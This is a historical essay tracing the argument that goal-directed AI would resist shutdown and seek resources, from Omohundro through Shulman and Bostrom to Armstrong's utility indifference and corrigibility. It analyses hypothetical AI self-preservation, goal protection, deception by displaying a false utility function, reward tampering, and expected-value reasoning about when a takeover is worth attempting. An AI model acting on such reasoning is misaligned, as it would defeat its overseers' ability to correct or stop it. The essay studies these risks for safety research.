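Omohundro did not think designers could make a ban on self-improvement work. If they deny a robot access to its source code, it can build an assistant that runs better algorithms, or run an improved program on top of the old one. If they give it a revulsion to changing itself, it can have another machine do the forbidden computation.

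A system that expects to rewrite itself also gains from making its goals explicit. Programmers may leave a goal implicit in the details of an algorithm, and the system could lose that goal when it replaces the algorithm. Explicit goals also help when goals conflict. If the designers want the robot to play draughts as well as chess, it has to decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other.

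This gives the robot a reason to write its goals down, but not yet a reason to write them as a utility function. To supply one, Omohundro used the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann had extended to events without agreed odds. Their proofs begin with axioms, rules that a rational agent's preferences are supposed to obey. At the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007, Omohundro pointed out that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way need not obey any such axioms. He thought it would be a stronger argument to show that disobeying them leaves the system worse off (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

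He called such a loss a vulnerability, meaning that a system uses up resources with no benefit by its own standards. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). His simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive from one to the next and end up where they started, with less fuel.

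The chess robot could lose computing time in the same way if it preferred marble chessmen to wooden ones, glass to marble, and wooden to glass, and was willing to give up one minute of computing time for each exchange.

| Exchange | Chessmen the robot then has | Computing time left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Wooden | 60 minutes |
| Wooden for marble | Marble | 59 minutes |
| Marble for glass | Glass | 58 minutes |
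| Glass for wooden | Wooden | 57 minutes |

The robot approved of every trade, yet it now has the same chess set it started with and three minutes less. After twenty rounds, a trader with the other two sets would have taken the whole hour. A utility function rules this out because it gives each set a number, and three numbers can't form a circle in which each is larger than the next.

The other vulnerabilities involve bets. Suppose exactly one of two players will win a tournament, and the robot assigns each a 0.6 chance. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first player wins, and 60 cents for the same ticket on the second. It spends $1.20 and collects one dollar whoever wins. The robot can avoid this only if its probabilities for the two players add up to 1. The full theorem covers choices with known outcomes, objective odds (as in roulette) and subjective odds (as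 in a horse race). Under this theorem, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Animals have vulnerabilities too. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this weakness only if such bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring males had. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system could look for its weaknesses and repair them before anyone exploited them. He added at the AGI conference that it would do so only if the repair did not take too many resources, so he expected systems to approach perfect rationality without necessarily reaching it.

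### The drives that follow

Once the robot has a utility function, it will resist changes to that function, for the reason given earlier. Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist turns into one that burns books. To prevent this, the agent might lock copies of its utility function in safe places or use codes that detect and repair errors. Self-Aware Systems later added that the agent should store the copies far apart because damage is usually local.

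The robot also has a reason to protect its way of measuring utility. Suppose it keeps an internal register of games won. If its utility function refers to the number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the rats that ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres. A robot whose utility function refers to games actually won has strong reason to guard against a false count. His example of a system corrupting its own measure was Eurisko, an early program that rewarded rules for suggesting other useful rules. One of its rules added its own name to the list of those that deserved credit.

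Self-protection follows from the arithmetic given earlier. Omohundro described rational systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A chess robot can play more chess with more matter and energy, so one with a long time horizon has a reason to build a spaceship to fetch them. It also has no reason to avoid taking other people's resources unless its utility function counts harm to them.

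Omohundro's argument for the remaining drive, to use resources efficiently, is his most mathematical. Suppose the robot must divide 8 gigabytes of memory between two programs, one for openings and one for endgames. With *s* gigabytes, the opening program takes 36/*s* seconds per game and the endgame program takes 4/*s*. An equal division takes 9 + 1 = 10 seconds. Giving the opening program 6 gigabytes and the endgame program 2 takes 6 + 2 = 8 seconds, the minimum. At that point, a little extra memory would speed up either program at the same rate, one second per gigabyte, so moving memory from one to the other would gain nothing.

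Omohundro called this the resource balance principle. If two programs share space *S* and their running times are T₁(*s*) and T₂(*S* − *s*), the best division is where T₁ and T₂ fall equally fast as each program gets more space. He applied the principle to hardware, to the relative size of the heart and lungs, and to memory, where a system should keep a detailed record of an encounter with a tiger but compress or forget experiences that will not help it make decisions.

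The two papers group these tendencies differently.

| 2007 paper | 2008 paper |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement and economic rationality appear as the process that produces the drives | Drives to model and improve oneself, to clarify one's goals and to approximate rational behaviour |
| Self-preservation | Self-protection, with separate drives to protect the utility function and the system that measures utility |
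| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| Efficiency | Efficient use of resources |
| Creativity | Not listed |

Most of the longer list was already in the 2007 argument. At the Summit, for example, Omohundro treated protecting the utility function as part of self-preservation. The only drive he dropped from the longer list was creativity, the search for new subgoals that raise utility. He had hoped it would lead machines towards music, love and poetry, and called it much more human than the other three. The chess robot has a reason to look for new ways to win, but the argument doesn't show that it would value poetry.

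At the Summit, Omohundro chose the word "drive" because he saw an analogy with human drives, though Bostrom later thought the analogy misleading. Omohundro used the word only for a tendency that designers can counteract, so a chess robot that lets people switch it off does not refute his claim, as long as its designers gave it a reason to allow this.

### Goals that change and goals that end

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a system will protect its utility function. All three depend on the function being a physical object that takes up space and that others may be able to inspect.

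A system's utility might depend on the form of its own utility function. Omohundro imagined an agent that gains utility only while its stored utility function is zero. The agent should replace its function with zero, but it would then be what he called a zombie, with no reason to do anything further. He thought no sensible designer would build such an agent.

A very large utility function might also take up too much storage. If it included detailed instructions for a Martian invasion, a system short of memory might delete them as unlikely to matter. Omohundro compared this to throwing instruments out of a falling plane, and warned that the invasion might still happen.

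The exception he found most interesting concerns threats. Suppose a rival could steal a computer worth three games to the chess robot, and the robot would lose one more game by punishing the thief. The rival does not believe the robot would carry out a threat to punish it, so it takes the computer. But if the robot adds a term to its utility function that makes punishing a thief worth two games, it would gain one by punishing the theft, and a rival who knows this leaves the computer alone. By the robot's original function, which counts only games, the change has saved three games.

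This works only if the rival believes the change is real. A cunning robot would display a vengeful utility function and hide its real one. Omohundro suggested that an AI might prove its intentions by showing its source code, which humans cannot do. Alternatively, the two sides could examine a third program that would act for them, as people use an escrow agent.

None of these cases concerns whether a goal requires resources at all. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds goals such as using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro had once thought a harmless system of this restricted kind would be trivial to design. It would run on particular hardware for one year, then play the world chess champion and turn itself off. Its utility function would assign very low utility to leaving the hardware or staying on after the year.

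Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, found a flaw in the design. At the end of the year, the system can't be certain that a year has passed, or that its opponent was the champion rather than an impostor. Suppose it assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to turning itself off before it has played the real champion, and a probability of one in a thousand that it hasn't played him yet. Turning itself off then has an expected loss of 1,000. If the loss from another day of checking is only 100, it should stay on and check. Some doubt will remain the next day, and the system could use enormous resources investigating physics or the possibility that it is in a simulation.

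Omohundro tried to repair the design by giving the system no utility in worlds that differ from the one its designers expected, but noticed that it would then have no incentive to find out which world it was in. Let *p* be the probability that the world is as expected. An action worth *U* in that world has an expected utility of *pU* + (1 − *p*) × 0, and the common factor *p* doesn't affect which action is best. The system would act as if it were certain it was in the expected world, however small *p* became. Omohundro worried that a system's desires were affecting how it updates its beliefs. Strictly, its beliefs could stay accurate, but it would ignore them when choosing what to do, which is no safer.

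### Whether exploitation leads to the right utility function

The theorem about vulnerabilities shows that an unexploitable agent behaves as if it has some utility function. This is not enough to establish Omohundro's drives, because they follow only from certain utility functions.

A chess robot could assign utility 1 to every history in which it leaves its off switch alone and 0 to every other history. It would never resist shutdown, yet its preferences would not be circular, and if its probabilities were consistent, no trader could sell it a set of losing bets. A similar utility function can be constructed for any fixed pattern of behaviour by assigning 1 to the history that follows the pattern and 0 to the rest. Even the traveller who circles the San Francisco Bay has lost nothing if they enjoy the drive. The requirement to avoid exploitation therefore excludes very little until somebody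 specifies what the agent cares about.

Omohundro's drives require a utility function that depends on results in the world, such as games won, that an agent can better achieve by staying on and controlling more resources. His best reply is that he assumed this from the start, when he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish goals in the world. He also allowed that designers could counteract the drives by choosing the utility function carefully. People usually build machines to get results, so a machine whose only goal is to leave its switch alone would be unusual.

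This reply preserves the prediction that the chess robot will resist shutdown, but the theorem then contributes little to that prediction. The robot resists because its goal is to win games and it cannot win them when it is off. Without the theorem, Omohundro could still predict resistance from any competent machine with such a goal, but he could not show that self-improvement leads systems "of any design" to have such a goal. A system that starts with no lasting goal about the world could remove all its circular preferences and still not acquire one.

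An agent with incomplete preferences may also avoid exploitation. Suppose the robot prefers eleven games of chess to ten, but has no preference between either of these and five games of draughts. An ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences, because the number for the draughts would have to equal two different numbers. The robot might trade eleven games of chess for the draughts, then the draughts for ten games of chess, and so lose a game. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up.

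A defender of Omohundro can answer that a robot following this rule acts, after the first exchange, as if the draughts were worth at least eleven games of chess. Over time its choices may resemble those of an agent with a complete utility function. But the offers it happens to receive determine which function that is, and the rule gives it no new reason to stay switched on.

Other critics have doubted that the argument applies to chess programs at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined it in. A program that searches only sequences of chess moves cannot choose to break into another computer, because that is not a chess move. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, however fast their hardware. Omohundro's robot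 is different because it has a model of the world that includes the off switch and the people near it. The post anticipates the reply that designers might extend the search space.

The drives also give an agent less reason for violence when it might lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Suppose the robot can play 40 games a day by cooperating with people, or 100 by taking over their computers. If a failed takeover would lead to its destruction, the robot should attempt one only if the chance of success is above 40%. A weaker AI is therefore less likely to attack, as well as less likely to succeed if it does.

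Omohundro had considered similar limits. At the Summit he proposed "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stored energy so that it can be used only with a key the system holds. The weak system would throw away the key if attacked, so a stronger system has a reason to trade instead. Such limits are reasons for caution about what the drives would lead an AI to do, but they don't remove the drives, since a robot that trades for energy still seeks energy.

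### Omohundro and the Singularity Institute

Omohundro's method is the best evidence that he worked out the argument himself. In "Convergent Subgoals", Yudkowsky reasoned about supergoals and subgoals and did not use the theorem about exploitable preferences. Omohundro started from software that optimises itself and used the economics of rational choice to predict what it would do. His resource balance principle grew out of the trade-off between a program's size and its speed, which he explained at length at Stanford. Yudkowsky's section has no equivalent principle.

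Their examples also differ. In his 2007 and 2008 talks, Omohundro used a chess robot, a bird and a bumper, and cities a short drive apart. He did not mention the stranger from Aldebaran with identical goals, an important exception to self-protection that we might expect a reader of "Convergent Subgoals" to include. Both men discussed wireheading, but by March 2008 Omohundro was describing it as something many people worried about, so his use of the word doesn't identify a single source.

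The documented contacts begin in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's own conference, which had an audience of about a thousand. Omohundro referred in his talk to a quotation from I. J. Good that "Eliezer" had mentioned, so Yudkowsky had already spoken. Omohundro also told the audience that he had written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. The main claim, the four drives and the chess program that resists being shut off therefore predate anything he could have learned at that meeting.

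Omohundro's transcripts are better evidence for this date than his papers. The versions of the papers on his website are revisions dated 21 and 25 January 2008, so either may contain passages added after it was first posted. The transcript of his Summit talk was online by the end of October 2007.

Omohundro already had ties to the institute by then. On 1 October, Omohundro (2007) wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007* that he was on the institute's Advisory Board and that it was doing important work. That month the institute also interviewed him for 25 minutes about self-improving AI. People usually know an organization before joining its advisory board, so he probably knew the institute's concerns before the Summit, and perhaps before he wrote the paper.

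Omohundro also had contact with two people who had endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Goertzel co-edited the volume in which *The Basic AI Drives* appeared. Drexler attended the Stanford talk and interrupted to say that Omohundro was overstating what one of Drexler's designs could do. Either could have told Omohundro about convergent subgoals, but their endorsements are weak evidence that they did, because the text is long and only three pages of it cover the subject.

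Shulman certainly influenced Omohundro. In Memphis on 3 March 2008, Omohundro said he had made several additions to the paper because of comments from people in the room, particularly Shulman. He credited Shulman with the case in which an agent changes its goals to make a threat credible. Sixteen days later he told another audience that "my colleagues and I" had discovered the three exceptions, and that Shulman's objection to the one-year chess machine had shaken him.

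Peter (2008) heard Omohundro speak that month and reports in a blog post, *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, that Omohundro said he had largely stopped working to create intelligent software because he was concerned about how to specify an AI's goals safely. According to the post, Shulman's objection contributed to that decision, but Omohundro had already argued that a chess machine would resist shutdown. Shulman's objection made him less confident that a restricted goal would prevent that resistance.

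Peter also noticed that Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's. He found Omohundro's argument better organised and more likely to convince mainstream researchers, partly because it did not depend on how fast AI would improve. Peter thought Omohundro was leaning towards a remedy in which many AIs restrain one another, whereas Yudkowsky was certain that the first self-improving AI could become powerful enough to take over the world. We would expect similar concerns whether Omohundro had listened to Yudkowsky or the two had thought separately about what a machine with a fixed goal would do.

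Omohundro very probably derived the drives himself, but the exception about threats came from Shulman, as Omohundro acknowledged. Omohundro shared a background and a social circle with Yudkowsky, which is the third of the four degrees of dependence set out earlier. He may also have taken the problem from that circle, since the institute had been asking for years what a self-improving AI would want. He had very likely discussed the subject with Yudkowsky by the time he revised the papers in January 2008. It is uncertain whether he knew the conclusion of "Convergent Subgoals" before he wrote the first paper. If he did, he found a new argument for a claim he already knew, and the two versions are not a multiple discovery.

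## Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, 2009–2014

Bostrom published "The Superintelligent Will" in May 2012, four years after Omohundro's paper on the basic AI drives was published. He argued for the orthogonality thesis, about which final goals an intelligent agent can have, and the instrumental convergence thesis, about what agents with different final goals have in common. He credited Omohundro with the pioneering work on convergence, but he dropped the economic theorem, argued directly from means to ends, and stated more carefully when the conclusion fails.

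### The thesis and its qualifications

Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He claims that several such values exist and infers that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis combines a claim about what is useful with a prediction about what agents will do.

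Bostrom's thesis applies to a wide range of final goals and situations, but not to all of them. An agent that cares only about the present moment has no reason to survive, and something usually helpful, such as a second computer, is worthless if there is no electricity to run it. Bostrom wrote "likely" because an agent has to recognise that an instrumental value would help before it can act on it. He thought recognition becomes more likely as intelligence increases, so he concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means and ends far better than any human. Even an agent that recognises a reason to pursue an instrumental value may have a stronger reason not to.

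Bostrom varies how strongly he states the thesis. In his abstract, he says that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, without the qualifier "likely". Just before the formal statement he writes "almost any intelligent agent", but in the statement itself he writes "many". His arguments support only the weakest version, because he gives exceptions for every value on his list.

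He also denied that convergence makes an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence might use means that nobody has thought of, including undiscovered physics. A weak chess player can similarly predict that a grandmaster will protect the king but not which moves the grandmaster will make.

### Survival, goals, reasoning and technology

Bostrom extended the argument for self-preservation from the chess robot to any agent whose final goals reach some way into the future. He thought keeping those goals was more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself exactly or move to another body, so it may lose a particular body without losing anything it cares about. He imagined populations of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by what they remember or can do.

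Bostrom's "goal-content integrity" covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. He described four circumstances in which an agent might change even its final goals. Omohundro had already described versions of three of them.

| Bostrom's reason for changing a final goal (2012) | Omohundro's earlier case |
|---|---|
| Others can inspect the agent's goals, so a new goal can make its promises believable | An agent adds a term for punishing thieves, and thieves stay away |
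| Others have preferences about the agent's goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate | None |
| The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate | An agent gains utility only while its stored utility function is zero |
| Storing part of the goal costs more than that part is likely to be worth | A system short of memory deletes its instructions for a Martian invasion |

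In the last case, suppose the instructions would save the chess robot 1,000 games in an invasion, and the chance of an invasion is one in a thousand. Keeping them saves one game on average, so the robot should delete them if the memory they occupy loses it two games.

People also change their final goals. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet care much about children.

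Better reasoning and more information usually help an agent choose well, but Bostrom thought that cognitive enhancement is sometimes not worth the resources it requires. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

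Bostrom agreed with Omohundro that a bookie could exploit an agent with inconsistent probabilities, but denied that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never bets, or expects to meet no clever bookies, has little to lose. A robot that gives each of two rival players a 0.6 chance of winning could lose 20 cents on a pair of tickets. If it expects to meet one such bookie in its lifetime, it should not spend more than 20 cents' worth of computing time on correcting its probabilities. Omohundro had acknowledged that correcting inconsistencies takes resources, but he still listed approximately rational behaviour as a drive, whereas Bostrom left it off his list.

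Bostrom made an exception for an agent that could become the first superintelligence and whose goals have no natural limit. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so it would place a very high value on improving its reasoning.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. Whether a technology counts as better depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their trade had good reason to oppose them. Developing a technology and learning to use it also takes resources. Even an agent that nobody could oppose might not develop a technology, because it has no use for it or has already committed not to. Bostrom's example was a world government that is unsure of its own stability and avoids weapons that would make its collapse more destructive.

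### Resources and an agent without rivals

Bostrom used the term singleton for an agent that has no significant rivals and can decide global policy alone. His most extreme conclusions concern a superintelligent singleton. People often accumulate wealth beyond their basic needs for social reasons, such as status. A singleton has nobody to impress, so one might expect it to stop accumulating resources once it has enough computers to run its own mind.

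He thought this was entirely unwarranted. With mature technology, an agent can use matter and energy for almost any goal and can acquire them with little effort. After it launches a single self-copying space probe, the probe and its descendants can colonise much of the observable universe with no further effort from the agent. Even a singleton that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to use the planet.

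Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion. Suppose an agent values a gain *t* years from now at *d*<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value, where *d* is less than 1. Launching another probe in year *t* uses resources worth *c* and brings in resources worth *b*, already adjusted for the wait between launch and arrival. The launch is worth *d*<sup>*t*</sup>(*b* − *c*) today. This shrinks as *t* grows but stays positive as long as *b* is greater than *c*, because the agent discounts both by the same factor.

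A modest goal would not guarantee modest behaviour either. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to verify that it had made 32, and then to check the verification. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as it has no better use for the resources. Shulman had found the same difficulty in Omohundro's one-year chess machine.

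Most of this depends on the absence of rivals, since an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Expansion may also not be worthwhile if space travel takes too many resources. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood what a superintelligence should do if it was unsure whether others existed. It might even suspect that it was living in a simulation run by one of them. Omohundro had given rivals much more attention, discussing thieves, threats and scrambled energy. Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited expansion is therefore stronger than Omohundro's, but it covers fewer agents and does not apply, for example, to a chess robot whose operators can still overpower it.

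### How the two theses work together

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom took no position on whether this preference is irrational, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

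Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, since a sufficiently strong desire might override beliefs. He also accepted some limits, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that designers would find it easy to give an AI the goal they want.

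Two years earlier, in *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had treated the same question as a dispute between Hume and Immanuel Kant. He wrote that if Kant was right to connect rationality with morality, and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids much of this dispute, because a machine might be excellent at achieving its goals without understanding moral truths, even if those truths motivate everyone who fully understands them.

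Bostrom proposed three ways to predict an AI's behaviour, even if it could want almost anything. People could rely on the intentions of competent designers, or on the known motives of a person whose brain the AI copies. They could also look for convergent instrumental reasons, which requires almost no knowledge of the AI's final goal.

The danger comes from combining the two theses, not from convergence alone. If all highly intelligent agents cared about people, they might seek resources to help them. But a superintelligence might care only about calculating digits of pi, and in many situations it would then have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom remarked that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. He added that such an agent might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, then destroy them as soon as it expected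 that to produce more.

### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

Bostrom credited Omohundro in the same footnote in which he objected to the word "drive", granting that the underlying idea is the same and calling Omohundro's two papers "pioneering". He didn't list the differences between their treatments, the clearest of which are his doubts about exploitable bets, his conditions for each value, his account of a singleton, and the connection with orthogonality.

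Bostrom's account also differs somewhat from Omohundro's because it describes reasons rather than drives. An agent's reason to survive depends on its goals and circumstances, so it can disappear when they change. If an identical spare robot will play the remaining games, the chess robot has no separate urge to survive that it must overcome. But Omohundro had also derived his drives from what would help a system reach its goals, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

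The exceptions are better evidence of inheritance than the main claim. Two people who thought separately about preserving goals might both notice that a promise requires a believable motive, but they would be less likely to both think of deleting part of a utility function to save memory. Omohundro credited the case of credible commitments to Shulman in 2008, and Bostrom referred readers to Shulman's 2010 paper on the subject.

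Some evidence suggests that Bostrom also owed a debt to Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) had already used the word "convergent" and argued that an agent needs a successor with the same goals more than it needs its own survival. Bostrom cited two later works by Yudkowsky, one from a book that Bostrom had co-edited, but not *Creating Friendly AI*. But the footnote that mentions Omohundro also cites Chalmers, who recommended *Creating Friendly AI* for a much fuller treatment of an AI's values. Bostrom could easily have come across the 2001 argument, though "convergent" is ordinary enough that he might have chosen the word himself.

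The best argument that Bostrom discovered the thesis independently starts from his 2003 paperclip example, in which a machine protects its goal and acquires resources. He might have generalised it privately before reading Omohundro, but he didn't claim this in his 2012 article. He would also have had little reason to call Omohundro's papers pioneering if he had reached the general claim first.

Bostrom's position at Oxford doesn't make his thesis an independent discovery either. Omohundro's papers were public, and people moved easily between the groups interested in them. Bostrom thanked both Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, and Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. He took a result he already knew and stated it more clearly, which is the closest of the four degrees of dependence.

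Bostrom's argument doesn't use Omohundro's theorem about exploitation, so the article still supports the prediction for someone who rejects the theorem. But Bostrom knew the conclusion before he wrote the argument, so his agreement with Omohundro is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would have been.

The two names can make the idea look like two discoveries. For example, Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Basic AI drive* defines the drives in Omohundro's terms and lists instrumental convergence as a separate, related entry.

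### How the idea spread

In February 2009 Omohundro posted a video and transcript of his talk in Memphis, so people could follow the argument without reading the conference volume. That year Chalmers accepted an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York, which prompted him to write his article. In it, he cited both of Omohundro's papers and thanked Shulman for comments.

Chalmers gave a similar warning, though he did not discuss the drives one by one. If a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he wrote, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He said that his main themes had been discussed many times, mostly outside universities, and that he wanted to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. A forum post, *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, welcomed the article because writers on the subject could now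 cite a leading philosopher in a peer-reviewed journal. Bostrom cited the article two years later.

Shulman took up Omohundro's drives in 2010 and asked how people might weaken an AI's incentive to attack. He suggested building AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In the earlier example, the chess robot could play 40 games a day by cooperating or 100 after a successful takeover, so attempting a takeover made sense only if its chance of success was above 40%. If the robot has no use for more than 50 games a day, that threshold rises to 80%. If people also promise it enough computing time for 45 games, and it believes them, the threshold rises to 90%.

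Bostrom's 32-paperclip example shows that an agent with a limited goal may still want more resources to check that it has met the goal. But if each extra check is worth very little to the agent, it has little reason to risk being destroyed for one. Shulman's proposal could therefore still work while people are strong enough to make attacking them dangerous for the agent.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined the drives most carefully in these years, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They treated Omohundro's paper as one of five famous predictions about AI, along with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. According to a forum version, *AI prediction case study 5*, they wrote the study for the proceedings of the AGI-12 conference, so the analysis predates the 2014 paper.

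They divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AIs of ordinary design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain, because at every step the drives help an AI achieve its goal. The strong claim required further assumptions.

They tested the claim on humans, who are relevant examples of intelligent agents if an AI could have any motivation a person has, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. Yet people are not expected utility maximisers, and many avoid improving their reasoning or turn down powerful careers. So either AIs would have different motives from many humans, or those humans would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Bostrom's version fits the human evidence better because it predicts only that many agents will pursue a convergent value, and only when they recognise that it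 helps and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Armstrong and colleagues also doubted that an AI would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain, so an AI that isn't sure it can write down everything it values has reason to avoid becoming one. An agent that is exploitable in theory also need not lose much in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they rarely keep falling for the same trick until they have nothing left. An AI with similar good sense would face little pressure to become perfectly rational, unless competitors exploited its every weakness.

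They still thought the drives were useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers could explain how a particular AI would differ from the model and whether the difference would make it safer. Critics had also proposed many easy ways to avoid the danger, and defenders had found a flaw in each, which they counted in favour of similar warnings about AI.

This was a serious test, but people close to the idea carried it out. Armstrong worked with Bostrom, and the authors thanked Bostrom, Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute for their help. These ties make their criticisms more persuasive, but also mean that the favourable verdict on the weak claim did not come from outsiders.

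The idea reached many more readers through *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which has a chapter with the same title as the 2012 article and the same five values as headings. IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, published a post that explained the thesis and credited it to Bostrom. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the thesis to human control, warning that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

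In the acknowledgements, Bostrom described the writing process as "fairly permeable". Ideas from the book had entered a wider conversation while he was writing it, and ideas from outside had entered the book, through more influences than he could document. He thanked Armstrong, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell for extensive discussions, but Omohundro is not on that list. Three of the four people who wrote "Corrigibility" and one of the four who wrote "The Off-Switch Game" had therefore talked with Bostrom about the subject of his book before their own papers appeared.

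## From utility indifference to corrigibility, 2010–2016

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that many goal-directed agents would have a reason to resist shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, looked for a way to remove that reason. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he proposed adding a term to the agent's utility function that gives the agent exactly what it would lose by being destroyed. In 2014, he and three researchers at MIRI tested a version of this method in *Corrigibility* and found that it did not meet several of the conditions they had set.

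### Armstrong's compensating term

Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and an observer with a detonator who is ready to blow it up if it turns against people. This offers little protection against a very intelligent AI, which would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the observer. But an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to interfere with them. In a forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong supposed that an attempt to take over has a 1% chance of failing if the AI ignores the observer, and a 2% chance if it also tries to control the observer. An indifferent AI would ignore the observer, who could then destroy it.

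Designers could try to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of taking over, but they would have to know what counts as taking over and how much the AI would value it. If they knew that, they could make taking over worthless to the AI and would not need the explosives. Armstrong wanted a method that works even when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow.

He put a random event between the detonator and the explosives, such as a quantum measurement that almost always sets them off. Consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds in which the explosives go off, weighted by probability, and U₀ the average for the worlds in which they fail. If the explosives fail, Armstrong's method leaves the world's utility *u* unchanged. If they go off, it replaces *u* with

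*u* − U₁ + U₀.

Suppose the chess robot would win ten more games if the explosives failed and none if they went off. Then U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 10, so the adjusted utility of being blown up is 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, the robot's expected utility is *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 10, which is 10 for every *p*. Armstrong proved that an agent with the adjusted utility function makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the probability of an explosion.

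The robot therefore behaves as if the explosives will fail, though it knows they probably won't. A commenter on the forum pointed out that designers could get the same behaviour by making the AI certain that the explosives will fail. Armstrong preferred to leave its beliefs accurate. An AI with a false belief might work out that people had planted the belief and, since it would still prefer to survive, try to correct it.

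Bostrom found a flaw in Armstrong's first version, which compared all the worlds with an explosion to all the worlds without one. For example, take four equally likely worlds, where the two without an explosion are worth 2 and 0, and the two with one are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the method adds 1 to each world with an explosion. If the AI then learns something that rules out the worthless world without an explosion and one of the worlds with an explosion, the remaining worlds are worth 2 if the explosives fail and 1 if they go off, so the AI is no longer indifferent. Armstrong solved this by comparing only worlds that the AI cannot tell apart before the measurement.

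He used a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could learn that the explosives were certain to go off, U₀ would be an average over no possible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also expected the AI to keep the compensating term if it rewrote itself, but warned that this was an assumption and that the AI might undermine the term in other ways.

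Armstrong had not worked out the danger independently. He cited Omohundro for the assumption that an AI would probably have a utility function. He supported the claim that it would seize the detonator with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk and a forthcoming paper Armstrong had written with Bostrom and two others.

### What corrigibility requires

"Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, requires more than indifference to being destroyed. A corrigible system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems. These requirements resemble the cooperative safeguards Yudkowsky had described in 2001.

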